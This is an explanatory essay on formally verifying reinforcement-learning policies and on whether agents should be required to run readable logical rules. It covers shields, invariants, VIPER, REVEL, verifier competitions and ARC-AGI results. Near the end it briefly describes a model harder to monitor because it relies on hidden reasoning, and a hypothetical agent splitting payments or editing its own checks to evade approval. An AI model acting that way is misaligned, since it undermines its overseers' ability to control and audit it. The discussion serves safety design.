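1. If `has_coffee` and `above_office`, move down.
2. If `has_coffee`, move right.
3. If `has_coffee` and `plant_right`, move up.

The robot moves right only under the second rule, which takes effect when it has coffee and the first rule does not apply. Any violation must therefore make this formula true:

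`has_coffee` ∧ ¬(`has_coffee` ∧ `above_office`) ∧ `plant_right`

A *solver* is a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that there are none. Here it finds a counterexample in which `has_coffee` and `plant_right` are true and `above_office` is false. The third rule should have moved the robot up, but it can never take effect because the second rule covers every case in which the third applies.

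The repair is to swap the two rules back. The robot then moves right only if the plant rule does not apply either, so the formula gains a condition:

`has_coffee` ∧ ¬(`has_coffee` ∧ `above_office`) ∧ ¬(`has_coffee` ∧ `plant_right`) ∧ `plant_right`

No combination of values can make this formula true, because it requires `has_coffee` and `plant_right` to both be true and also requires that they not both be true. The property therefore holds for all 32 combinations of the five predicates. A person could check 32 cases by hand, but 50 predicates would give about 10¹⁵ cases. A solver can often rule out huge groups of them at once.

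### Checking whole runs

The repaired robot can still move up into a second plant. This does not violate the property in the solver query, which covers only moves to the right.

A proof of "never hit a plant" therefore has to specify the layout. The usual method is to find an *inductive invariant*, a statement about the robot's situation that meets three conditions:

- It is true at the start.
- If it is true before a step, it is still true afterwards.
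- It is false in every collision.

The first two conditions make the statement true forever, and the third then rules out collisions. (The winning region of a shield is an invariant of this kind.)

The original corridor has one plant, in the middle of the lower row. In the model, each move takes the robot one square, a move into a wall leaves it where it is, and the run ends at delivery. The invariant is "the robot is not on the plant's square", which is true at the start and false in a collision. The second condition needs to be checked only for the three squares next to the plant.

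| Robot's square | Move that would hit the plant | Move with coffee | Move without coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left of the plant | right | up | left |
| Right of the plant | left | right | up |
| Above the plant | down | right | left |

The robot never makes the dangerous move, so the proof is complete.

Now suppose the office has a slippery doormat, and a robot that leaves the office to the left slides across the next square into the plant. This never happens, because the robot is never at the office without coffee. But the proof no longer works, because the invariant allows the robot to be at the office without coffee, and from there the last rule, "otherwise, move left", causes a collision. The proof works with a stronger invariant, that the robot is neither on the plant's square nor at the office without coffee. The robot could reach the office without coffee only by moving right from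 the square to its left or down from the square above. Without coffee, it moves up from the square to the left of the office and left from the square above, so the stronger invariant also holds after every step. Checking an invariant is usually much easier than finding one that is strong enough.

We need a separate argument to prove that the coffee arrives. We can count the steps left on the robot's route. This count starts at 11 and falls by 1 with every move, so the robot must reach the office.

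### What VIPER's trees made provable

Bastani and colleagues' most complete proof about a VIPER tree is for a simplified version of Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. The player loses if the paddle misses the ball at the bottom of the screen. Five numbers describe the state: two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the paddle.

The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves at least 1 unit vertically per step, so a trip down and back takes at most 40 steps. The goal is to prove that a ball starting in the upper half always returns there within 40 steps. If it does, the same argument applies again from there, so the player never loses.

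The researchers wrote the ball's motion and the tree's choices over those steps as one formula and gave it to the Z3 solver. The tree had only 31 nodes and had played perfectly in tests, but Z3 found a counterexample. If the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can move back and forth and miss it. One repair the researchers found adds a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in this situation, and another lengthens the paddle from 8 units to 9. With either repair, Z3 proved that the player never loses. Each check took about five seconds.

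The original neural network did not have this fault, but Bastani and colleagues point out that they cannot know whether it has others. The proof covers only the tree, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to use the tree to play. Even if the network chose the same action as the tree in 99.9% of states, it could still lose in one of the remaining states.

The proofs for cart-pole, the pole-balancing task, are more limited. Z3 took 1.5 seconds to prove that a tree with a single test keeps the pole close to upright, but only for the first ten steps and with a linear approximation of the physics. The researchers also wanted to prove *stability*, meaning that the cart and pole settle at their target. Neither the network nor the tree copied from it was stable. Both still had perfect scores because the score required only that the pole did not fall.

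They therefore copied a controller from classical control theory into another small tree. To prove this tree stable, they used a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and always falling as the system moves. It serves the same purpose as the office robot's count of remaining steps. The proof uses a more accurate approximation of the physics and covers every starting state where all four measurements are within 0.03 of the target.

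The researchers had no model of the Atari version of Pong, so they could not prove that their 769-node tree never loses. They instead measured its *robustness*, or how far the inputs can change before the policy picks a different action. Suppose a robot stops if a plant is less than 0.5 metres away, and its sensor reads 0.7 metres. The reading can fall by 0.2 metres before the robot's action changes. In a larger tree, a program finds the nearest leaf with a different action. The search took under three seconds for each of five game states. Reluplex, then a leading tool for checking neural networks, took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for a neural policy in four of those states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

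### Keeping a verified policy during learning

VIPER verifies a policy only after training, so it can't protect a robot while it learns in a real office. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) introduced REVEL, which keeps the robot safe during training. It combines a neural policy with a symbolic one and an invariant used to prove that the symbolic policy is safe. At each step, the neural policy proposes an action, and a monitor computes every state that could follow in the worst case. The robot takes the action if all of these states satisfy the invariant, and otherwise the symbolic policy chooses instead.

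For a heavy office robot, the invariant could be "the robot can still stop before it reaches the plant", and the symbolic policy could be to brake. Suppose braking slows the robot by 1 metre per second every second, so it needs v²/2 metres to stop from speed v. The robot is 1 metre from the plant, and the network outputs the action "drive at 1.2 metres per second for the next half-second". That would leave 0.4 metres, but the robot would need 1.2²/2 = 0.72 metres to stop. The monitor therefore rejects the action, and the robot brakes.

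REVEL also improves the symbolic policy during training. It starts with one that a person wrote, then repeats three steps:

1. Train a network to imitate the symbolic policy.
2. Improve the network with reinforcement learning, with the monitor running.
3. Search for a new symbolic policy that behaves like the improved combination and that software can prove safe.

The symbolic policies divide the states into regions and use a linear formula in each, which makes them easy to verify. The software never has to verify the network. Anderson and colleagues report that the best tools of the time could not verify any of their networks within half an hour.

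REVEL was tested on ten control tasks. Two neural methods, including one designed for safe exploration, each broke the safety rules on eight of them. On one road-following task, they averaged 1,130 and 8,526 violations per training run. REVEL performed about as well as the ordinary neural method, or better, on seven tasks. It also outperformed a version with a fixed symbolic policy on four tasks, because an overly cautious fixed policy keeps intervening unnecessarily.

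The proofs add a lot of training time, however. On eight of the tasks, updating the symbolic policy took 87% of the training time on average. In one case, these updates took seven hours, while training the network took 16 minutes. The researchers also had to build a worst-case model of each environment by hand. They warn that users who get the model or the safety property wrong may feel a false sense of security.

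### Verifying the network itself

Engineers need a tree or a symbolic policy for verification only if it is easier to verify than a neural network. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard it is to answer questions about three kinds of model: *free binary decision diagrams*, a class that includes decision trees; single weighted sums; and neural networks. All the models take true-or-false inputs and give a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the robot moves right.

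| Question about an answer | Decision diagrams | Weighted sums | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these particular inputs guarantee it? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Can changing at most k inputs reverse it? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Is there a set of at most k inputs that guarantees it? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many combinations of the rest give "yes"? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

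"Polynomial" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. For the other classes, every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. Σ₂ᵖ is probably harder than NP, and #P is probably harder than both.

The solver query about moving right is an example of the first question. A program can answer it for the robot's decision tree by following every branch that is possible when `plant_right` is true and checking that none ends in "right". A neural network has no such list of branches, and in the worst case a program may have to try an exponential number of combinations.

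Questions about a policy can be restricted to realistic inputs, with a second model classifying which inputs are realistic. *Hard to Explain* (2024) proves that if either model is a neural network, many of these questions are as hard as the unrestricted versions are for a neural network. A tree can therefore lose its advantage when a neural network determines which inputs are realistic.

The results for trees do not extend to all rules. A long enough rule list can express any logical formula, and checking whether such a list always gives the same answer is coNP-complete too. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability.

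#### How current tools work

These are worst cases, and practical tools do much better on many networks. Most begin by calculating bounds. Consider a tiny network that computes

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

and suppose we want to prove that y is at most 1 whenever x is between −1 and 1. Each term is between 0 and 1, so adding the bounds shows only that y is at most 2. The tool then splits the range. If x is between 0 and 1, the second term is 0 and y is at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, the first term is 0 and y is again at most 1. That completes the proof. A large network may need a great many splits, since each neuron can double the number of cases.

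An annual competition compares these tools on standard tasks. Each task gives a network, a range of inputs, a property and a time limit, and the tool must find a proof or a counterexample. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) ranked seven tools and had 16 groups of tasks in its main track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) ranked 13 tools on 24 groups.

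The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A deliberately simple tool settled 1,551. The table shows the range of networks in the main track.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Typical property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | The certificate is valid in every state within set limits |
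| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | The turn advice is acceptable throughout a range of situations |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Tiny changes to one image do not change its label |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 | Changes to some or all pixels of one image do not change its label |

The tools have improved a lot on the aircraft networks. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished, while the 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each. The controller tasks are the closest to the office robot. Each combines the policy, the system's motion and the safety limits in one network, and the tool has to check that an invariant excludes unsafe states and still holds after every step. Proofs about whole runs are therefore no longer limited to symbolic policies, at least for small controllers with a few measured inputs.

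The properties proved for image classifiers are much weaker. A proof that tiny changes to a photograph of a fern leave its label unchanged does not show that the label is right, or that the network recognises other ferns. These proofs can also be slow. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained to be verifiable. Even with 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier α,β-CROWN failed to settle 5% of 60,000 tasks, and 14% for the worst network. A proof for a camera-driven robot would also need a model of how every possible scene turns into pixels.

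The verifiers can be wrong. In the 2026 main track, eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, returned at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a required counterexample. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, although computers round numbers when running a real network. The organisers want every tool to eventually output a proof that a separate program can check.

### Testing a policy with its own rules

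Rules can help engineers find faults even when a proof is not feasible. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) introduced a testing method called LEGIBLE. It records what a neural policy does and extracts rules that describe some of its decisions, such as "Pac-Man does not go north if there is a wall to the north". A person then supplies symmetries of the environment. In Pac-Man, a quarter turn changes this rule into "do not go east if there is a wall to the east", and two more turns give the rules for south and west.

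LEGIBLE enforces each group of rules while the policy plays. If the average return rises significantly, the policy has learned something useful in one situation but failed to apply it in a similar one. The rules also indicate which situations to look at.

In six versions of Pac-Man, between 8% and 16% of the rule groups revealed a weakness, compared with at most 2% of tests that changed random actions. On five simulated driving tasks, 5% to 16% of the rule groups did, but randomly generated rules revealed more weaknesses on three of the tasks. Some of these results may be false alarms, because the researchers used a significance threshold of 5% for each test.

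Enforcing the most useful rules together raised the average return in the largest Pac-Man level from 1,591 to 2,014, while doubling the training time did not help. On one highway task, the return rose from 48 to 194, compared with 74 after extra training. These repairs are useful, but they are not proofs, because the rules describe only part of the policy and a test that finds no weakness does not show what would happen in situations that never came up.

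### When the model of the environment is wrong

A proof about whole runs depends on a model of the environment, as a shield does. A language model can write this model as code, whose predictions are then checked against recorded experience. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, shows how such a world model can pass this check and still be unsuitable for planning.

In the experiments, a language model wrote the rules of a board game as a program, and a planning algorithm used the program to look ahead and choose moves. The program passed the check if it predicted every move correctly in a sample of random games. In one game on a small board, the researcher left a tie-break rule out of the instructions. That rule decided only 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players.

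A program without the tie-break rule could pass the check with 100% accuracy, and it was right about more than 98% of the states that the planner considered. But the states it got wrong were the ones that decided games, so the planner won only 40.4% of its games against an opponent with the correct rules, compared with 49.5% when both players had those rules.

If random play triggers a rule with probability r per game, a sample of N games misses it with probability (1 − r)ᴺ. Aguilar Martín multiplies this probability by the harm of not knowing the rule, here 9.1 percentage points, to get the expected harm. With r = 0.025, 100 games miss the rule 8% of the time, so the expected harm is 0.7 points. If not knowing the rule did the same harm but the rule came up in only one random game in 1,000, 100 games would miss it 90% of the time, and the expected harm would be 8.2 points.

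The language model translated the written rules into code correctly, but it did not infer the missing rule from more examples, even ones chosen to show it. Completing the instructions worked better than adding examples.

Checking situations that a good player reaches also helps find errors. In a second game, where players must infer hidden information, a deliberately faulty program made no errors in 8,156 checks on random games and then lost every game it played. When the researcher replaced one of the 2,000 random games with a game played by a trusted planner, the check found four errors.

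The slippery doormat could cause the same problem for the office robot. If nobody records a robot leaving the office to the left, a model built from the recordings will represent the mat as ordinary floor. A solver could then prove that a policy is safe even though the policy sends the robot across the mat and into the plant.

### Cheaper proofs

Until recently, one of the main objections to verification was the effort it required. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that proving software correct has historically taken experts years. In a project with the company Theorem, Anthropic's AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs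 to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026).

Nobody has to read all those lines to trust them, because a proof checker rejects every invalid proof. If a language model writes nonsense, it has to try again (Kleppmann, *Prediction*, 2025). In mathematics, Claude used the same method to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took 11 days and 13 million lines of Lean (Anthropic, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, 2026).

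Language models are also making verification tools easier to build. The runner-up in the 2026 network verification competition was vibecheck, which its developers built in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It settled 3,108 tasks, 56 fewer than the winner, with no incorrect results.

None of these projects verified a reinforcement learning policy, but the same approach should help with policies too. A language model could propose an invariant for the office robot, and a solver could check the three conditions. If the proposal were wrong, the check would fail and the model could propose another.

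People would still have to decide what to prove. The software proofs, for example, show that 239 particular test programs finish without a crash or memory error, not that their results are correct. The proofs cover only inputs under 64 megabytes and a model of one type of processor and operating system, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

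For the office robot, someone has to decide whether brushing against a leaf counts as hitting a plant, find out which floors are slippery, and test whether `plant_right` is true for a brown fern as well as a green one. A proof checker cannot detect a mistake in any of these steps. If the owner later buys a new doormat, the proof still holds only for the office as it was before, so someone has to update the model and run the proof again.

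## Should agents be required to execute logical functions?

Rules can be easier to read and verify than networks, so it is tempting to conclude that high-stakes agents should have to run on logic. Taken literally, this requirement excludes nothing. A digital computer stores every input as bits and computes every output with "and", "or" and "not", so any neural network that runs on one already executes a logical function. (If the policy picks actions at random, the random bits are extra inputs.)

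An engineer could even write out a neural network's function as a purely logical formula. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes a few hundred logic gates, so the formula for a network with a million weights would have hundreds of millions of operations and be no easier to read than the weights.

### What the requirement has to limit

A useful requirement could start by limiting the policy's size. The simplest way to write a policy in logic is a table with one row for every combination of predicates. The office robot's five predicates need 32 rows. Twenty predicates need 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 rows, and for a 64 × 64 black-and-white image, the number of rows has more than 1,200 digits. Rules are shorter than tables because one rule can cover many rows, but how much shorter depends on the vocabulary.

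Suppose a robot may enter a corridor only when the light is on, and the light is on when an odd number of its 20 switches are up. The robot needs only one rule if it has the predicate `light_on`. If its predicates are the switch positions instead, it needs a separate rule for each of the 524,288 odd combinations, because every rule has to specify the positions of all 20 switches.

A designer can exploit this to satisfy any limit on size. "If `right_is_best`, move right" and three similar rules make up a complete policy for the office robot, but if a neural network computes `right_is_best`, an inspector can't learn from the rules how the robot chooses its moves. The requirement must therefore also cover what the predicates mean. An inspector can test `light_on` with a light meter, but would already need to know the best move to test `right_is_best`.

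A requirement that a policy could fail might allow at most 30 rules with four conditions each, using only predicates from an approved list, and set a minimum accuracy for each predicate. The numbers here are arbitrary.

### Three versions

Even then, the requirement can apply to different parts of an agent. Suppose the office robot has a camera and a neural network that can drive it.

- **Rules for every action.** Readable rules compute each movement. The network may report where the plants are, but it has no say in what the robot does about them.
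- **Rules for high-level choices.** Rules determine whether the robot fetches coffee, delivers it or recharges. Neural skills do the driving, as in NEXUS.
- **Rule checks on every action.** The network proposes each movement, and a shield or similar check blocks the ones that break a safety rule.

If the robot uses rules only for high-level choices, its owner knows why it is heading for the coffee machine, but it may still hit a plant on the way. Rule checks keep it from hitting plants if the model and predicates are right, but there may not be anyone who knows why it keeps circling the printer.

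### The case for a requirement

The argument for the strictest version has three premises:

1. People should not trust an agent in high-stakes use if nobody can read how it makes decisions.
2. People can inspect readable rules and prove things about them.
3. The loss of performance is acceptable.

Rudin (2019) defends the first and third in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS. Rudin also objects to explaining a black box with a second, simpler model. If the explanation matches the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

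This is good evidence about predictions from a table of meaningful facts, such as a person's age. Controlling a robot arm is a different problem, because it requires producing a stream of movements from pixels. Rudin's recommendation that organisations not use a black box for a high-stakes decision also applies only when an interpretable model performs equally well, so it does not cover cases where the rules perform worse.

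D'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, argues for a cycle in which researchers extract rules from a partly trained network, reason about the rules, and put the corrected knowledge back into the network before training continues. One aim is to improve safety by producing verifiable descriptions of parts of the network. *Fidelity* measures how closely the extracted rules match the network.

The cycle ends with a network, so the agent need not execute the rules. That leaves the gap Rudin describes, here between the rules and the network that acts. The same gap limited VIPER's proofs, which covered the tree but not its neural teacher. Executing the rules removes this gap, which is the best reason to require agents to execute rules and not merely be described by them.

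D'Avila Garcez also argues that rules stop errors from accumulating. If a network gets each step of an argument right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes ten steps correctly only about 60% of the time. A program can apply ten rules in a row without error. But if each rule is true in only 95% of cases, the conclusion can be just as unreliable, because applying rules exactly doesn't correct errors in the rules themselves.

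Extracting knowledge from networks is also a practical obstacle, and d'Avila Garcez calls it the main bottleneck of the approach. He describes it as "a daunting task, if not impossible" for networks as large as language models, and suggests extracting from small parts of a network during training instead.

### Proposals for provable safety

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro suggest letting neural networks learn how to do a task, then having AI extract what they learned as ordinary code. The code would come with a proof that it meets a specification, and secure hardware would run only code that has such a proof. People would have to trust the proof checker but would not need to understand the code.

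*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a more general scheme with three components. A *world model* predicts how actions affect the environment, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a checkable guarantee that the agent meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm, and the agent can still be a neural network.

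Neither proposal therefore supports requiring every policy to be human-readable. A proof about ten million lines of code is as good as one about ten lines if the specification and the world model are right. The second premise treats inspection and proof together, but they can favour different designs.

The main criticism concerns the world model. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs are about symbols, and that the most worrying threats involve parts of the world too complicated to model precisely enough. An engineer can model a robot's braking distance, but proving that a new molecule is harmless would require a model of the human body, and proving that a message will not manipulate its reader would require a model of the reader's mind.

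Supporters can reply that a model need not be precise if it is cautious. For example, a shield could assume that every floor is slippery. This works for braking, where the cautious action is obvious and has little downside. But a cautious model of chemistry might rule out nearly every new molecule, including the useful ones.

### How well the premises hold up

The first premise is too strong. Passengers trust pilots whose brains nobody can read, because of their training, their tests and the limits on what they may do. Neural agents can earn some trust in the same way. But pilots make different mistakes, whereas a thousand robots with the same network will all drive into the same brown fern. The risk of them all failing at once is a good reason to demand more evidence than a test record, though an independent check on each robot also helps.

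The third premise is true of some tasks and false of others. SYMPOL's readable trees beat a neural network in a grid world with lava but scored far below one at landing a spacecraft. There is no general figure for how much performance is lost by using readable rules, so a regulator would have to measure the loss task by task.

### The case against, with replies

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, argues that methods built on human knowledge of a subject tend to lose to general methods that use more computation. In chess, massive search beat programs that relied on human understanding of the game, and something similar happened in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. A policy made of hand-written rules also relies on human knowledge, so it seems likely to lose in the same way.

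Sutton's "bitter lesson" applies less clearly to rules that software learns or writes, because more computation can improve those too. Many symbolic systems also rely on search, one of the two general methods Sutton recommends. His examples are about performance, and a check that stops a robot from hitting plants isn't meant to drive better than the network.

Critics also see a dilemma in how strongly to push for readability. Deep learning works partly because a network is free to develop its own internal concepts. Strict limits on those concepts take away that freedom, while weak limits leave the network almost as hard to follow as before. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao et al., 2025) gives an idea of how much efficiency can be lost. Its small language models were trained with most weights fixed at zero so that people could trace individual computations, and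 they needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability.

The researchers had not put much effort into efficiency, so this overhead may shrink. More importantly, a limit hurts only if it excludes concepts the task needs. The office robot's task consists of coffee, plants and an office, and agents with rules or reward machines for such tasks often learn faster than agents without them. A designer who knows the right concepts can therefore avoid the dilemma. The objection still largely holds for open-ended work, because nobody has a complete list of the concepts needed.

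**Complexity moves into the predicates.** In the switches example, half a million rules can shrink to one when a sensor computes the predicate. If a neural network replaces the sensor, the difficulty moves into the network instead of disappearing. Wentworth goes further, arguing from labels that a named symbol is no easier to interpret than a neuron.

Moving the difficulty into the predicates can still be worthwhile. An engineer can test a plant detector on thousands of photographs, including brown ferns, without knowing anything about the robot's route. A whole driving policy is harder to test because the right action depends on everything else going on. The benefit disappears when predicates are as broad as the task, as with `right_is_best` or, for an assistant that writes emails, `message_is_appropriate`.

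One objection is that nobody would adopt such a design. In the online discussion *Why are neuro-symbolic systems not considered when it comes to AI Safety?*, a commenter asks who could change the industry's direction even if a safer design existed. By the commenter's figures, 77% of venture funding goes to existing AI approaches and 26% to OpenAI alone. A new company would have to build general AI by a different route before the large laboratories built it.

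Another commenter replies that a design with strong safety guarantees would easily attract money and staff. This commenter thinks neurosymbolic designs are neglected because nobody knows of one that is meaningfully safer than deep learning, but considers it a big mistake that so little alignment research looks for one. The first commenter agrees about the money and suggests the more modest plan of showing that the method works, is safer and causes only short delays, then persuading the leading developers to use it.

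Regulation could also force developers to adopt rules, and they may do so voluntarily where rules improve the product. AutoHarness stopped a language model from making illegal moves and helped it beat a larger one. Adoption is therefore a serious obstacle to replacing neural agents with rules, but a much smaller one to adding rule-based checks to them.

### AlexNot and the current scores

The argument about scale is partly empirical, and Case and Danger published an unusually direct test of it in 2026. For *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, they built AlexNot to see how far symbolic AI can get without a neural network.

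They tested it on ARC-AGI-2, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of grids, before and after an unstated rule is applied. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. No two puzzles share a rule, so memorising solutions doesn't help. People typically spend a couple of minutes on each puzzle.

AlexNot searches for a program that turns every "before" grid into its "after" grid. It repeatedly changes promising programs and keeps the better ones, with help from pattern-matchers for basic ideas such as movement and counting. It selects programs that compress the examples, meaning short programs that make few errors. A program that merely stored the "after" grids would make no errors, but it would not compress them because it would be about as long as the grids themselves.

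AlexNot scored 13.33%, using 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, which cost $0.000035. People can read all of its reasoning. Case and Danger describe AlexNot as on par with the top three entries in the 2025 contest and over 5,000 times cheaper. "On par" is generous, because ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, lists those entries' scores as 24.03%, 16.53% and 12.64%, so AlexNot would have come third. The contest also used a different, private set of puzzles.

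Neural systems have improved greatly since then. The table combines results from Case and Danger, Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026), Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), and ARC Prize's *Results*. NVARC is the neural system that won in 2025.

| System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | 13.33% | Public evaluation set |
| AlexNot combined with NVARC | 31.53% | Contest leaderboard |
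| Model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch | 35.69% | Contest, public leaderboard |
| Frieder's coding agents | 87.22% | Contest, public leaderboard |
| Fields Model, the 2026 winner | 91.25% | Contest, private set |
| GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | ARC Prize's own testing |

The puzzle sets differ, but not enough to explain a gap of more than 80 points. The combination with NVARC suggests that symbolic search can solve some puzzles that a network misses. It is unclear how many, because NVARC's own 24.03% came from the private set.

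These puzzles should also suit symbolic methods unusually well, because the grids arrive as exact numbers and every puzzle has a definite rule. Symbolic methods would be harder to apply to images, or in a business where many of the rules are unwritten. AlexNot is therefore a reason to take symbolic search that needs little compute seriously as a component, but weak evidence for requiring agents to do without neural decisions. Case and Danger reach a similar conclusion, saying that the field should become more symbolic than it is but should not return to purely symbolic AI.

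D'Avila Garcez wrote in December 2025 that relying on scale had failed, and that general intelligence is best measured by how well a system adapts to novelty from a few examples. ARC-AGI-2 was designed to measure this ability, and within a year large neural models had nearly solved it. But some of them did this by writing rules, which complicates the comparison between scale and symbolic methods.

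### When a neural model writes the rules

Frieder's system combines the two approaches. Several copies of a language model work separately on each puzzle, writing programs that transform the grids and testing them on the examples. The rules are symbolic, as in AlexNot, but a network with 176 billion parameters proposes them. In RHO and AutoHarness, a model also writes symbolic policies, which then run without it.

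This option answers several of the objections. Better models write better programs, so the rules benefit from scale. Developers are already adopting the method because it works. A model can also choose its own concepts while it searches, and only the finished program has to be readable. D'Avila Garcez accepts that agents that generate and then manipulate code count as neurosymbolic, but warns that the safety concerns about such agents come from running code without a formal account of what it means.

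But an agent can write rules without being bound by them. In Frieder's system, another agent inspects the solutions and revises the candidate answers, so an answer can differ from what any program produced. The difference is clearer in ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules and goals the player must discover. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the model wrote down the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

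In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls this "*extraordinarily* vindicating" after nearly a decade of campaigning for symbolic world models, but adds that nobody outside knows how the system works or how robust the ability is. The model also appears harder to monitor than earlier ones, according to Marcus.

ARC Prize's own tests suggest the written rules were only part of what the model relied on. In the standard set-up, Astra could carry forward only notes it had chosen to keep, and it scored 62.7%. It scored 99.9% in a second set-up, where it also kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. Faisal reports similar gaps for two later results: 70.3% against 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 49.8% against 97.5% for Gemini 4 Argon. The second set-up also handles long conversations differently, so hidden reasoning may not account for the whole difference. Even so, someone who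 read only the notes would have missed a good deal. The notes can also be cryptic. One that Marcus reproduces begins "L8: hub q2 (8↓)".

Other systems give written rules a stronger role. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho, in which a neural model can hand over planning to an executable model of the game that has survived attempts to disprove it. Tycho scored 100% on the public demonstration games. Another entry, Retrodict, requires a proposed rule to reproduce everything recorded so far before the agent may act on it in the real game. This is a good check, but a rule, like Aguilar Martín's board-game programs, can fit the record and still be wrong.

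An agent meets the requirement only if no network can change the program's output and the program stays fixed long enough for someone to check it. Suppose the office robot's owner asks it to tidy a desk, and a language model writes 2,000 lines of new code to do so. A careful reviewer who reads 200 lines an hour would need ten hours to check them. If the robot writes new code for every request and runs it immediately, the network still makes the decisions and the program only carries them out. A short specification and an automatic proof could replace the reviewer for checking properties such as "never hit a plant", but not for judging whether the desk is tidy.

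### Narrow controllers

A *narrow controller* does one job with a few measured inputs, such as keeping a pole upright or a vehicle in its lane. Rules for every action are realistic here. If a small decision tree controls the system as well as a neural network does, Rudin's condition holds, and an organisation that deploys the network anyway should have to explain why.

Agents should not be required to execute logical functions in every case. If a neural network lands a spacecraft safely and logical rules control it badly, requiring the rules makes the landing more dangerous. Verifiers can now prove safety properties of small neural controllers directly, so when a regulator wants a guarantee, it makes more sense to require the proof and let engineers choose the policy. There is a better reason to require rules when operators need to be able to diagnose faults.

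**Rules for high-level choices** are useful when a controller switches between modes, such as cruising and emergency braking, and someone may later need to find out why it switched. The rules don't guarantee anything about how the controller behaves within a mode. They matter less for narrow controllers, because many of these have no high-level choices to make.

**Rule checks on every action** are the easiest requirement to justify. The hazards are usually few and measurable, and engineers can build a cautious model of how the system moves. The network keeps most of its performance because the check overrides it only near danger. An overcautious check can still stop a controller from doing its job, and a faulty sensor can make the check fail. But where engineers can state and measure the hazard, requiring a check is reasonable and demands far less than requiring a readable policy.

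### General agents

A general agent takes on tasks that its designers did not foresee, such as fixing a program, booking a trip or running an experiment. No tested vocabulary covers all of these tasks, and even on the small, clean puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, the best purely symbolic result is far behind the neural ones. Requiring rules for every action would therefore effectively ban general agents for the time being. Someone who favours a ban should argue for it on the grounds of what these agents might do, because there is little evidence so far that developers could meet the requirement by trying harder.

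**Rules for high-level choices** are technically easy to add to such an agent, but people can learn less from them than it appears. An agent could follow a readable plan with steps such as "research the question", "write the code" and "test it", but "research the question" covers both reading an encyclopedia and breaking into a database. In Seaquest, "surface" describes a narrow range of behaviour that researchers can test, whereas the name of a broader skill rules out less. A readable plan helps people follow what an agent is doing, but it is a weak basis for trusting the agent.

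**Rule checks on every action** work well where a computer already records the relevant facts exactly, such as which file a command would delete or the amount of a payment. A company can require approval for any payment over $100 by its agent, and software can enforce this however the agent's network works. The designer has to consider sequences of actions, since an agent could split a $500 payment into five. A running total, much like the counter in a counting reward automaton, would detect this. The check must also be outside the agent's control, because otherwise the agent could edit the rule or write a script that bypasses it.

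Other important rules have no exact predicate. Whether an agent follows "Do not mislead the user" depends on what the user already believes, and a neural grader can misjudge this or be manipulated. Agents can also cause harm in ways nobody listed. It is reasonable to require hard checks on payments, deletions, network access and other actions that software can identify reliably, but an agent that passes all of them can still give its user dangerous advice.
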